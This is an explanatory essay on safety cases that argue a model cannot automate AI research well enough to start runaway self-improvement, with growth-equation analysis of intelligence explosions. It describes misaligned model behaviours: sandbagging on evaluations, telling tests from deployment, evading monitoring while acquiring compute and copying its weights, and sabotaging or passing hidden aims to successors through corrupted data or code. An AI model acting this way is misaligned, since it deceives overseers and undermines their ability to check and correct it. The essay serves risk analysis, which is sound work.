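# Inability to automate AI research as an argument against runaway misaligned self-improvement

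## Self-improving AI, safety cases and arguments from inability

Some conclusions about the safety of AI models rest on a claim of incapacity. The model, so the claim runs, cannot do enough AI research to improve itself or to speed up the building of later models, so even a model with bad aims could not start a runaway gain in capability. This is an inability argument: an argument that a model is too weak to cause a given harm, even if it tried and no safeguard stopped it. The claim has become harder to make. In November 2026 METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, found that the developer Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, mostly because of AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

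### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numerical weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such a model in stages. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the network then processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task.

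Post-training prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they have the model produce outputs, then reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can often grade the outputs. Developers then add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work in a loop, and deploy the result to customers or their own staff. Acquiring the resources to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

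Every stage leaves choices open, such as which data to keep, how large to make the network and which tasks to reward. AI research and development (AI R&D) is largely about making those choices well. Researchers try an idea in a small training run, compare the results and use large amounts of computing power only on what seems to work. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* described the daily work in 2025 as adjusting hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run), running thousands of tests, comparing outputs and getting more performance from the same hardware. This work includes both routine coding and judgement about which experiments should get the available chips.

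A model could contribute at any of these points, so "self-improvement" covers more than a model rewriting its own weights. A model could also write a better scaffold for itself or produce training data for a successor, meaning a later model that it helps to build. Gains can also come without a new pre-training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

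### Good's intelligence explosion, and what misalignment adds

The worry about runaway self-improvement long predates current models. The statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

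Good did not mean this as a reason to stop, since he opened the essay by asserting that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. In the passage that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he described the machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

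Good's machine outdoes people at everything, but his argument relies only on its ability to design machines. A system that surpassed people at AI research and little else would be enough. A critic can therefore argue that a given model cannot start the explosion if it lacks that ability. Good's "unquestionably" is also open to a separate doubt, since each round of improvement might bring a smaller gain than the last, or computing power might run short.

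Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system contributes to the next improvement, is a weaker idea than an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reserves the term "software-driven intelligence explosion" for a loop strong enough to keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. According to the paper, some version of the loop already operates, because AI companies report that using AI speeds up their internal research. Whether the loop can sustain itself is still an open question, and it is now central to the field. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) with Chan, Winter and others.

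Fast progress would strain oversight even if every model behaved well, since people would have less time for each check. Misalignment also means that Good's condition no longer holds. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. If such a model does the research, it helps produce its successors' training data, reward signals and test code, and could use that work to pass on its own aims or leave flaws in place. People might not notice, because they already find models hard to interpret, and Transformer raised the possibility that AI-designed successors would develop in ways that humans struggle to track.

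Self-improvement becomes runaway when it speeds up with each round and becomes too fast for people to check or stop. If misaligned models take part in it, the feared result is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often have to write a safety case before a system enters service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot perform this harmful task". Evidence is a fact that people can trust, such as a test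 result. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. It matters much because a low test score proves little until someone explains why the test stands in for the real task.

AI fits this tradition badly. The designers of an aircraft control system work to a specification and can list most of the ways it might fail. Developers of AI models discover what a model can do after training it, as Lee and colleagues point out, and its abilities change again with prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds.

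*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to catastrophic risks from AI. In its version of a safety case, a developer argues that the probability of its AI causing a catastrophe over a set period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold; the paper gives 0.1% as an example. Deployment includes the developer's internal use of the model, for example to automate machine learning research. The developer first defines the system and its setting, then specifies the unacceptable outcomes, and then argues that neither the system's parts nor their interactions will cause those outcomes.

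They also want independent experts to write an opposing "risk case". They cite a complaint from the review of the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft that safety cases tend to leave out hazards, which reviewers then fail to notice. This matters for self-improvement because a model might contribute to better AI in a way that nobody thought to test.

### The standard inability argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm, like a robber who is an infant. A control argument is that the developer's restrictions, such as monitoring, will stop a model that might otherwise cause harm, like a robber who is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will reliably behave as intended, like a robber who does not steal. A deference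 argument is that a credible AI adviser says the system is safe, much as an owner might believe the head of the security service.

The inability argument, in its standard form, consists of six claims:

1. A red team (testers who play the part of an adversary) has identified strategies by which users or the model could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
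3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them, for example on human demonstrations.
4. Fine-tuning reliably draws out the model's ability on those tasks.
5. The model will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, during deployment.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the model itself.

Testers can use proxy tasks instead of having a model attempt a strategy in full. One strategy the paper lists is for a model to survive and copy itself on the internet while it accumulates money. An example of a proxy task is using a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A model that cannot do this is unlikely to support itself online. Success would be much weaker evidence that it can, because opening an account is only a small part of the strategy.

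Testers fine-tune the model because inability is harder to show than ability. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts or that the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on worked examples makes both explanations less likely but does not rule them out. There may be too few examples, or they may teach a method that does not suit the model, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. The argument assumes that none of this happens, and Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand these assumptions well. The problem has since become less hypothetical, because models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

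The authors mainly address changes after the test with a margin of safety. Testers also give the model easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails those too, a modest improvement in scaffolds or know-how should not make it dangerous. A very weak model such as GPT-2 has a large margin. The margin shrinks as models improve, so the authors rate this kind of argument strong on the confidence it can give but weak on scalability, meaning how far it extends to more powerful systems. A system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The authors expected developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, then trustworthiness, then deference.

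AI research is an awkward case for this scheme because developers are trying to create the ability that the argument requires models to lack. OpenAI has said that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express reported, whereas no mainstream company sets out to sell a model that can build a bioweapon.

### How a cyber claim differs

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), sets out a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks. The argument is built from risk models with three parts: a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. In the paper's example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises,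 in which the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a prepared computer system. The developer has to show that the model does not raise the non-expert to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer may start with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. A list of attacks cannot cover new forms of attack, so the template relies on monitoring after release for those.

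A claim about self-improvement has no comparable list of attackers and targets. It concerns a process that changes the system under test. Later modification of the model is a complication for the developer to monitor in the cyber case, but here it is the hazard itself. A model that fails the proxy tasks in March may help write a scaffold that lets it pass them in June, or help train a successor that passes them.

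Two supports of the cyber argument are also weaker here. Evaluators can, with some difficulty, measure how well people of different skill levels perform on capture-the-flag exercises and set a threshold accordingly, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds no commonly agreed measure for the automation of AI research. Goemans and colleagues also treat sandbagging as less relevant when the concern is misuse by people, whereas a misaligned model may itself have reason to underperform deliberately on the evaluation.

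### Thresholds, rule-outs and system cards

Developers often state their claims in terms of capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, set in advance by the developer, that require stronger safeguards or further justification. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and several developers include such "if-then" commitments in theirs.

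A rule-out is a developer's published judgement that a model has not reached a threshold. It is in effect the conclusion of an inability argument, even if the developer does not spell out the steps. A developer may also be unable to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

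A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and its own judgement of the risks. Outsiders rely on system cards because they can rarely examine a model's development themselves, and they know least about models deployed internally. This gap is serious for self-improvement because a company can use a model for its own research well before releasing it. The models behind the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic were unreleased.

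## The argument, premise by premise

For self-improvement, the inability argument has five premises:

1. A misaligned model can cause a catastrophe by this route only through runaway self-improvement.
2. Runaway self-improvement needs AI research ability of at least some level L.
3. The model fails tests that any system at level L would pass.
4. The tests drew out the model's full ability.
5. All of this stays true until the next assessment.

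If all five premises hold, the model cannot cause a catastrophe by this route before the next assessment. L is whatever level a developer or critic chooses. Testers can check premises 3 and 4 by examining the model. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how AI progress works, so test scores can't settle them, and premise 5 is a forecast.

### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 is false if AI progress can become dangerous without speeding up in every round. Google DeepMind's safety agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats speed as the larger challenge of recursive improvement, because new capabilities could arrive before researchers have developed mitigations. One large jump in speed might be enough to cause this. The relevant evidence is the pace of progress compared with the time developers need to test and correct a model. A developer can make premise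 1 true by definition if it counts only runaway cases as "this route", but the conclusion then covers fewer cases.

Premise 2 is false if a system below L can take part in a runaway loop. People or additional copies of the model might make up for what it lacks, or some narrower route might need less ability. The premise also depends on the unstated assumption that the red team has found every route to self-improvement. Evidence on the premise comes from studies of what limits AI progress and from economic models of feedback loops.

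Premise 3 fails if the model passes the tests, or if the tests are so hard or so badly graded that a system at level L would fail them too. Testers can check for the second problem by giving the same tasks to people at that level.

Developers can also run out of usable tests. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have thought the chance was 40%. METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low, based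 on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Premise 4 is false if the testers used a poor scaffold or too little computing power, or if the model held back. Clymer and colleagues treat failure after reinforcement learning as weaker evidence for the premise than failure after training on human demonstrations, because reinforcement learning rewards successes that the model happens upon but does not directly encourage an intelligent search for them. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* gives a newer reason to doubt the premise. Three researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake. A model that hid only its capabilities would need to tell them apart, though the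 study does not show that any model underperformed.

Premise 5 is false if the model gains enough ability after the test. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers keep testing during deployment, or forecast ability from training compute. Continued testing helps only if the weights stay secure, because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy. The relevant evidence is how far below L the model scored, how fast scores are rising and how long the developer will wait before the next assessment. Premise 5 covers only the assessed model, so a successor needs its own assessment.

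### Unauthorised and developer-led self-improvement

The five premises can describe two different scenarios. In the unauthorised scenario, a model improves itself without permission, using computing power it has obtained for itself. In the developer-led scenario, the developer uses the model to build successors, and the model conceals its aims or passes them on.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier literature, outlines the unauthorised scenario. A misaligned model works out when nobody is monitoring it, deceives or persuades people into providing resources, then uses them to improve and copy itself. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, describes some of the steps in more detail. The model mines cryptocurrency or exploits flaws in blockchain programs, rents outside servers with the money and copies its weights there. Lermen notes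 that AI systems have already done each of these things separately. However, copying weights only duplicates the model, and the unauthorised scenario also requires the model to improve itself.

An informal trial suggests that an AI model acting alone may be held back more by a lack of computing power than by a lack of technical skill. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. After a single prompt, the system trained a small model without further help. When Conitzer asked for a better one, it tried out and evaluated various changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it, which did not surprise Conitzer given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. However,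 he adds that a few key algorithmic improvements might let an AI train a model more powerful than itself.

The two scenarios ask different things of the model:

| Requirement | Unauthorised scenario | Developer-led scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The model has to steal, rent or earn it | The company supplies it |
| Research direction | The model has to choose the questions | Staff choose them |
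| Code and experiments | The model does all the work | The model does part of the work |
| Judging results | The model has to recognise a real gain | Staff and automated tests help |
| Permission | The model has to avoid detection throughout | Staff approve the work |
| Misaligned aims | The model has to preserve them in what it builds | The model has to get them, or a useful flaw, past reviewers |

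A developer can rebut the unauthorised scenario by showing that the model fails to meet the requirement in any one row of the table. A model that is a good researcher still cannot carry out the scenario if it cannot get enough chips or stay hidden for the weeks that a large training run takes.

In the developer-led scenario, the model needs far less independent research ability, because people supply the computing power, direction and approval. It only has to be useful enough for the company to rely on it. The risk then depends on whether the model can influence its successor without anyone noticing, which tests of research ability do not measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a plan in which each aligned model helps align the next one, and sabotage matters most in this kind of work.

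A model may have difficulty passing its goals on to its successor intact. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, includes the problem of how an agent could get a more intelligent successor to pursue the agent's own goals. One reason this is hard is that an agent may not fully understand itself or its goals. Weakening a safety test or leaving a flaw in the training data requires less of the model, because it does not have to specify its successor's goals.

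Human approval can make up for this only if the people who give it can judge what they approve. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group on recursive self-improvement, which had to ask whether the term still applies when people supply some of the steps, the hardware or the approval. He thinks AI already speeds up the overall process while people carry out some of the steps. He worries that people will lose track of the work and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a program has labelled someone "high-risk" and may never go against the label.

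Premise 2 therefore needs a different L for each scenario. In the unauthorised scenario, L can be close to the whole job of an AI research team. In the developer-led scenario, L is the smallest contribution that would either set off runaway self-improvement through the company's own research or let a misaligned model shape its successor unnoticed.

### A model that writes the code but cannot choose the question

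A model might write most of a company's training code but be unable to tell which research questions are worth asking. If L means the ability to do AI research from start to finish, this model is below L and counts as safe under the argument.

For the unauthorised scenario, that is mostly right. A model that cannot choose a research question has no obvious way to direct its own improvement. It might still make progress by trial and error, since, as Conitzer points out, researchers sometimes stumble on a good idea just by trying many things. But trial and error on that scale takes a lot of computing power, which a model acting alone would have trouble getting.

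The verdict does not follow for the developer-led scenario. In its review of Anthropic's report, METR raised nearly the same case, in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people keep control of the overall direction. METR thought this could still massively increase the rate of AI progress. It agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to call the risk low.

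The model in the example does less than METR's, since it only writes code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, offers a way to estimate how much that could matter. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa treats a researcher's output Y as the product of two inputs, code *c* and all other work *w*:

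Y = *c*^β × *w*^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that went on code before AI, which Kwa puts at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The pace of AI progress rises by less, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which pace = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. By that rule, with computing power unchanged, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast.

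These figures are uncertain. AI may write longer code for the same function, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as long, a more detailed version of Kwa's model puts the gain in a researcher's output at only about 1.8 to 2.1 times. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The estimate still shows that a model could speed up research considerably without choosing any research questions.

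It is less clear whether the gain could run away. That depends partly on how easily extra code can substitute for other work, which Kwa represents with the elasticity of substitution. At 0.5, the lowest value he finds plausible, his formula implies that even infinitely fast coding would raise a researcher's output only fourfold, because thinking and communication would then take up all the time. By Greenblatt's rule, the pace of progress would slightly more than double and then stop rising. At a value of 1 or more, output has no ceiling, although at 1 a tenfold gain in a researcher's output still takes a hundredfold increase in code. Kwa's data fit both possibilities.

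Stalling would not make the model safe either. Kwa calculates that if a company's computing power grew eightfold in two years while AI made its researchers 3.5 times as productive, AI progress would be about five times as fast. AI would account for only a doubling of the speed, and the extra chips for the rest. People might be unable to keep up with that speed even without a runaway feedback loop, so the example also gives a reason to doubt premise 1. A misaligned model that writes most of the training code is also well placed to leave flaws in it. Premise 2 can exclude this model from the unauthorised scenario, but to exclude it from the developer-led one, a developer needs a lower L or a different argument.

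### One copy and thousands of copies

Capability tests often give a task to one copy of a model, but a company can run thousands of copies at once. According to Lermen, Anthropic has already run thousands of agents in parallel on alignment research, and public statements discuss the possibility of hundreds of thousands of automated researchers.

Many attempts can make up for a low success rate. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand yields a useful improvement to training. A test with 20 attempts would find nothing 98% of the time, but 10,000 copies of the model making one attempt each would produce about ten improvements. The company then has to pick those ten out of the 10,000. If a short training run and a benchmark score are enough to identify them, this takes little judgement. If it takes an experienced researcher, the company can use its own staff, but a model acting alone has no such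 researchers.

Running more copies of an AI does not give a company more chips for experiments. If the company has computing power for a hundred experiments at a time, 10,000 copies cannot run more than a hundred. They can only design those experiments better and waste fewer of them.

Running many copies also makes the work harder to check. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that output. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because reviewers can sample, and nobody reads a human colleague's every thought either. But reviewers would depend heavily on other AI systems to summarise the rest, and Lermen considers it unclear whether developers can obtain a reliable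 system to do this.

A low score for one copy is therefore good evidence about what that copy could do alone, but premise 2 in the developer-led scenario concerns the whole company, including its staff, chips and all its copies. So METR recommended that Anthropic also consider other evidence, such as how algorithmic efficiency changes over time and how much the company spends on different inputs to AI R&D.

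### Would a model want to improve itself?

So far the argument has assumed that a misaligned model would try to improve itself if it could. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes this. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most models able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. A more capable successor might not share the model's goals, and could then threaten the model in the same way that advanced AI threatens people. (Salib notes that words such as "fear" can be read here as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

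His example is an AI that makes paper clips and builds a better version of itself. The AI could give its successor its own objective, but if that objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two become rivals. Even a shared objective would not solve the problem, because training often instils goals that merely correlate with the objective. The original may have come to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The original also cannot copy its real goals into its successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody can yet interpret.

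Salib then considers the order in which AI would gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved system. He expects the easiest to come first. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI follows the same order, a model would see the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment before doing so. Salib predicts that AI progress would pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". In an earlier economic model by Joshua Gans, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a paper-clip AI similarly refrains from any self-improvement that would lead to an accumulation of power. Salib considers two of that model's assumptions contestable: that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialised power-seeking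 systems, and that it cannot solve alignment.

Readers of a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, objected that some kinds of self-improvement seem to pose little risk to a model's goals, such as faster processors, more memory or narrow AI tools. They added that a model could make copies that delete themselves after finishing a task. Salib agreed that some improvements are safer, but thought them less likely to transform what a model can do. Another reader proposed small changes with regular backups, so that the model could undo any change that altered its goals. Salib answered that a model with altered goals would want to keep them and so would not go back. That answer works if the changed model checks itself, but it is weaker if an unchanged copy does the checking.

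Restraint would also have to be almost universal, because one model could build a successor even if 99 others declined. Salib answers that models might coordinate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code, and that only a few models would be able to improve themselves at first.

Salib's argument is weakest in the developer-led scenario, where the company decides whether to build a successor. He accepts that people could push AI past human level without help from self-improving AI. A misaligned model that expects to be replaced anyway has a reason to influence its successor. Salib suggests that models might try to stop human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He presents this as a possible protection for humanity, but it is also sabotage by a misaligned model.

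None of the five premises depends on who is right about this, because an inability argument already assumes that the model tries to cause the harm. Salib's claim is about what a capable model would choose to do, which makes it closer to a trustworthiness argument, and a developer would need evidence about the model's goals to use it. If he is right, his claim is an additional reason for reassurance.

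A model's motives affect the evidence for premise 4. A model that behaved as Salib describes would have a reason to do AI research badly, and evaluators could mistake its low scores for inability.

### Harms outside the argument

Even a sound version of the argument covers only catastrophes from runaway self-improvement. Salib writes that an AI might do things such as hack, deceive and control weapons without improving itself, and that people might use its help for things such as bioterrorism and chemical attacks. He thinks AI well short of superintelligence could pose dangers as serious as a nuclear war or a pandemic. A model below L could also sabotage safety research that proceeds at an ordinary pace.

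People might build a dangerously capable system mostly by themselves, too. Salib separately warns that narrow tools that are very good at AI research, but have no awareness of their own situation or goals, are a serious danger. He does not count their use as self-improvement, because people would be in charge. The system that people built with such a tool might still have misaligned aims, even though the tool had none to pass on.

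## When a feedback loop in AI research speeds up without limit

Premise 2 of the inability argument is that runaway self-improvement needs AI research ability of at least some level L. Whether that level exists and where it lies depend on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which speeds up progress. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Economists use growth equations to compare such effects, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these equations to AI.

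### The growth equation

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research group Forethought published in August, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of a given number of chips. A then improves at the rate

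dA/dt = k × N^p × A^(1−q)

where N is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent p is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If N is a fixed number of people, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them, so N rises in step with A. With a fixed number of chips, the equation becomes

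dA/dt = c × A^(1+g), where g = p − q

Here g is the gain from better AI researchers minus the loss from ideas getting harder to find. The constant c sets the starting speed and is larger for a company with more chips.

Integrating this equation from any starting value A₀ to 2A₀ gives the time that one doubling takes:

(1 − 2^(−g)) × A₀^(−g) / (c × g)

The next doubling starts from 2A₀ instead of A₀, and nothing else changes, so it takes 2^(−g) times as long. If g is 0.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, about 15 times the length of the first, and at that point the equation gives infinite software quality. If g is −0.1, each doubling takes about 107% as long as the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing.

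The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| g | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 107% | 13.9 years | Never |
| 0 | 100% | 10 years | Never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 2 years |

The sign of g matters less in the early years than the last column suggests. When g is 0.1, software has to become a thousand times better before its doubling time halves. The last row has the same pattern as a 1985 thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making chips faster. Each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of the AI researchers, which halves the time to the next doubling.

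Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Something would stop the process first, such as the physical limits of chips or a lack of training data. The equation can still describe the process well until then, and by then systems could be far more capable than today's.

L is roughly the ability at which g becomes positive. While people do all the research, g equals −q, and it rises towards p − q as AI takes over more of the work. If p is smaller than q, g never becomes positive, so no model, however capable, could start a runaway through software alone on a fixed number of chips.

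### Work that AI does not speed up

The equation leaves out any work that AI cannot do faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days of the work ten times faster but cannot speed up the other 20. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 days, so the project could never run more than five times faster.

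Several things could make up that remaining 20%. Experiments have to wait for chips, and more capable AI does not quickly increase the supply. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Some of the remaining work may be judgement, such as deciding whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a much larger model.

The ceiling of five applies only while AI can't speed up 20% of the work. If that share falls to 5%, the ceiling rises to 20 times. Developers can also change how they work to avoid the slow steps. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could keep improving one model through post-training instead of repeatedly training new ones from scratch. More efficient training would also let a system reach a given level of ability with less training. But Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much these methods can help, and no data on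 which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

A bottleneck can also end an acceleration that has already begun. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". In one of their examples, training a model requires two processes, and AI improves only one of them. As that process becomes cheaper, the other accounts for nearly all of the cost, and further progress on the first makes little difference. A spurt can also end because a technique is close to perfect. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency.

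Therefore, g can be positive for a time and then turn negative. That would limit how far a runaway goes, but the spurt could still take AI past the level that people can manage.

### The time taken by one round

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately speeding up the search for the next one. In practice, developers have to finish a better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the "generation time" and finds that it largely determines whether growth can become unlimited.

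If every round takes six months, the company completes ten rounds in five years, and ten finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is. Infinite growth in a finite time needs infinitely many rounds, so the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If they take a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Shortening them to half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on after a first round of one year is too slow, because the total time then grows without limit and growth never becomes infinite.

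*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. This requirement did not appear in earlier economic models because their equations were continuous. In those models, any value of g above zero leads to infinity. If generation times cannot fall below some minimum, the same returns give growth that is faster than exponential but always finite.

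Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A system can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but better pre-training takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking technology can take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate at first as AI replaced slow human steps, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once generation times could get no shorter, and finally level off.

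People could still lose control during such a sequence. Suppose each round improves software by 10% and takes six months, so software doubles about every 3.6 years. If AI shortened the rounds to a week but could not shorten them further, software would double about every seven weeks. Growth would never become infinite, but each round would be quicker than the last during the transition, and people would soon have only days to check each new system. That fits the definition of runaway self-improvement, which requires accelerating progress that people cannot check or stop, but not infinite growth.

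Ord's analysis also implies that a developer can learn only a limited amount from recent data. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months. Under the older models, this would count as growth towards infinity, but if the pattern continued, the measure would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. A loop that looks weak today could also strengthen later, for instance once AI learns to do a task that had been slowing the rest. Ord therefore treats the measured strength of the feedback as useful but limited evidence, and suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

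### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate the ratio r = p/q, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, g is positive. They can estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined how fast past research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that if AI took over the research, feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. This result depends on AI supplying the extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that software progress would not sustain its own acceleration without such a loop, so progress would slow under a fixed human workforce.

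Later estimates support the same conclusion. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9. If q were 0.5, g would range from 0.1 to 0.45, and each doubling would take from 93% to 73% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, r stayed in this range and nothing else held up progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

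These estimates don't establish that r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models badly specified, and they call for experiments. One problem is that researchers rarely observe software progress directly and usually infer it from the part of AI's improvement that growth in training compute does not explain. If some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, this method credits software with gains that would not have occurred without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better software raises capability only while there is enough computing power to use it. If the number of chips is fixed, progress then stops, even if AI keeps inventing better algorithms.

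### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Estimates of r describe what might happen after AI takes over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, try to measure the loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the work. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, it can if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

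r × (rise in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (rise in AI capability per unit of software progress) > 1

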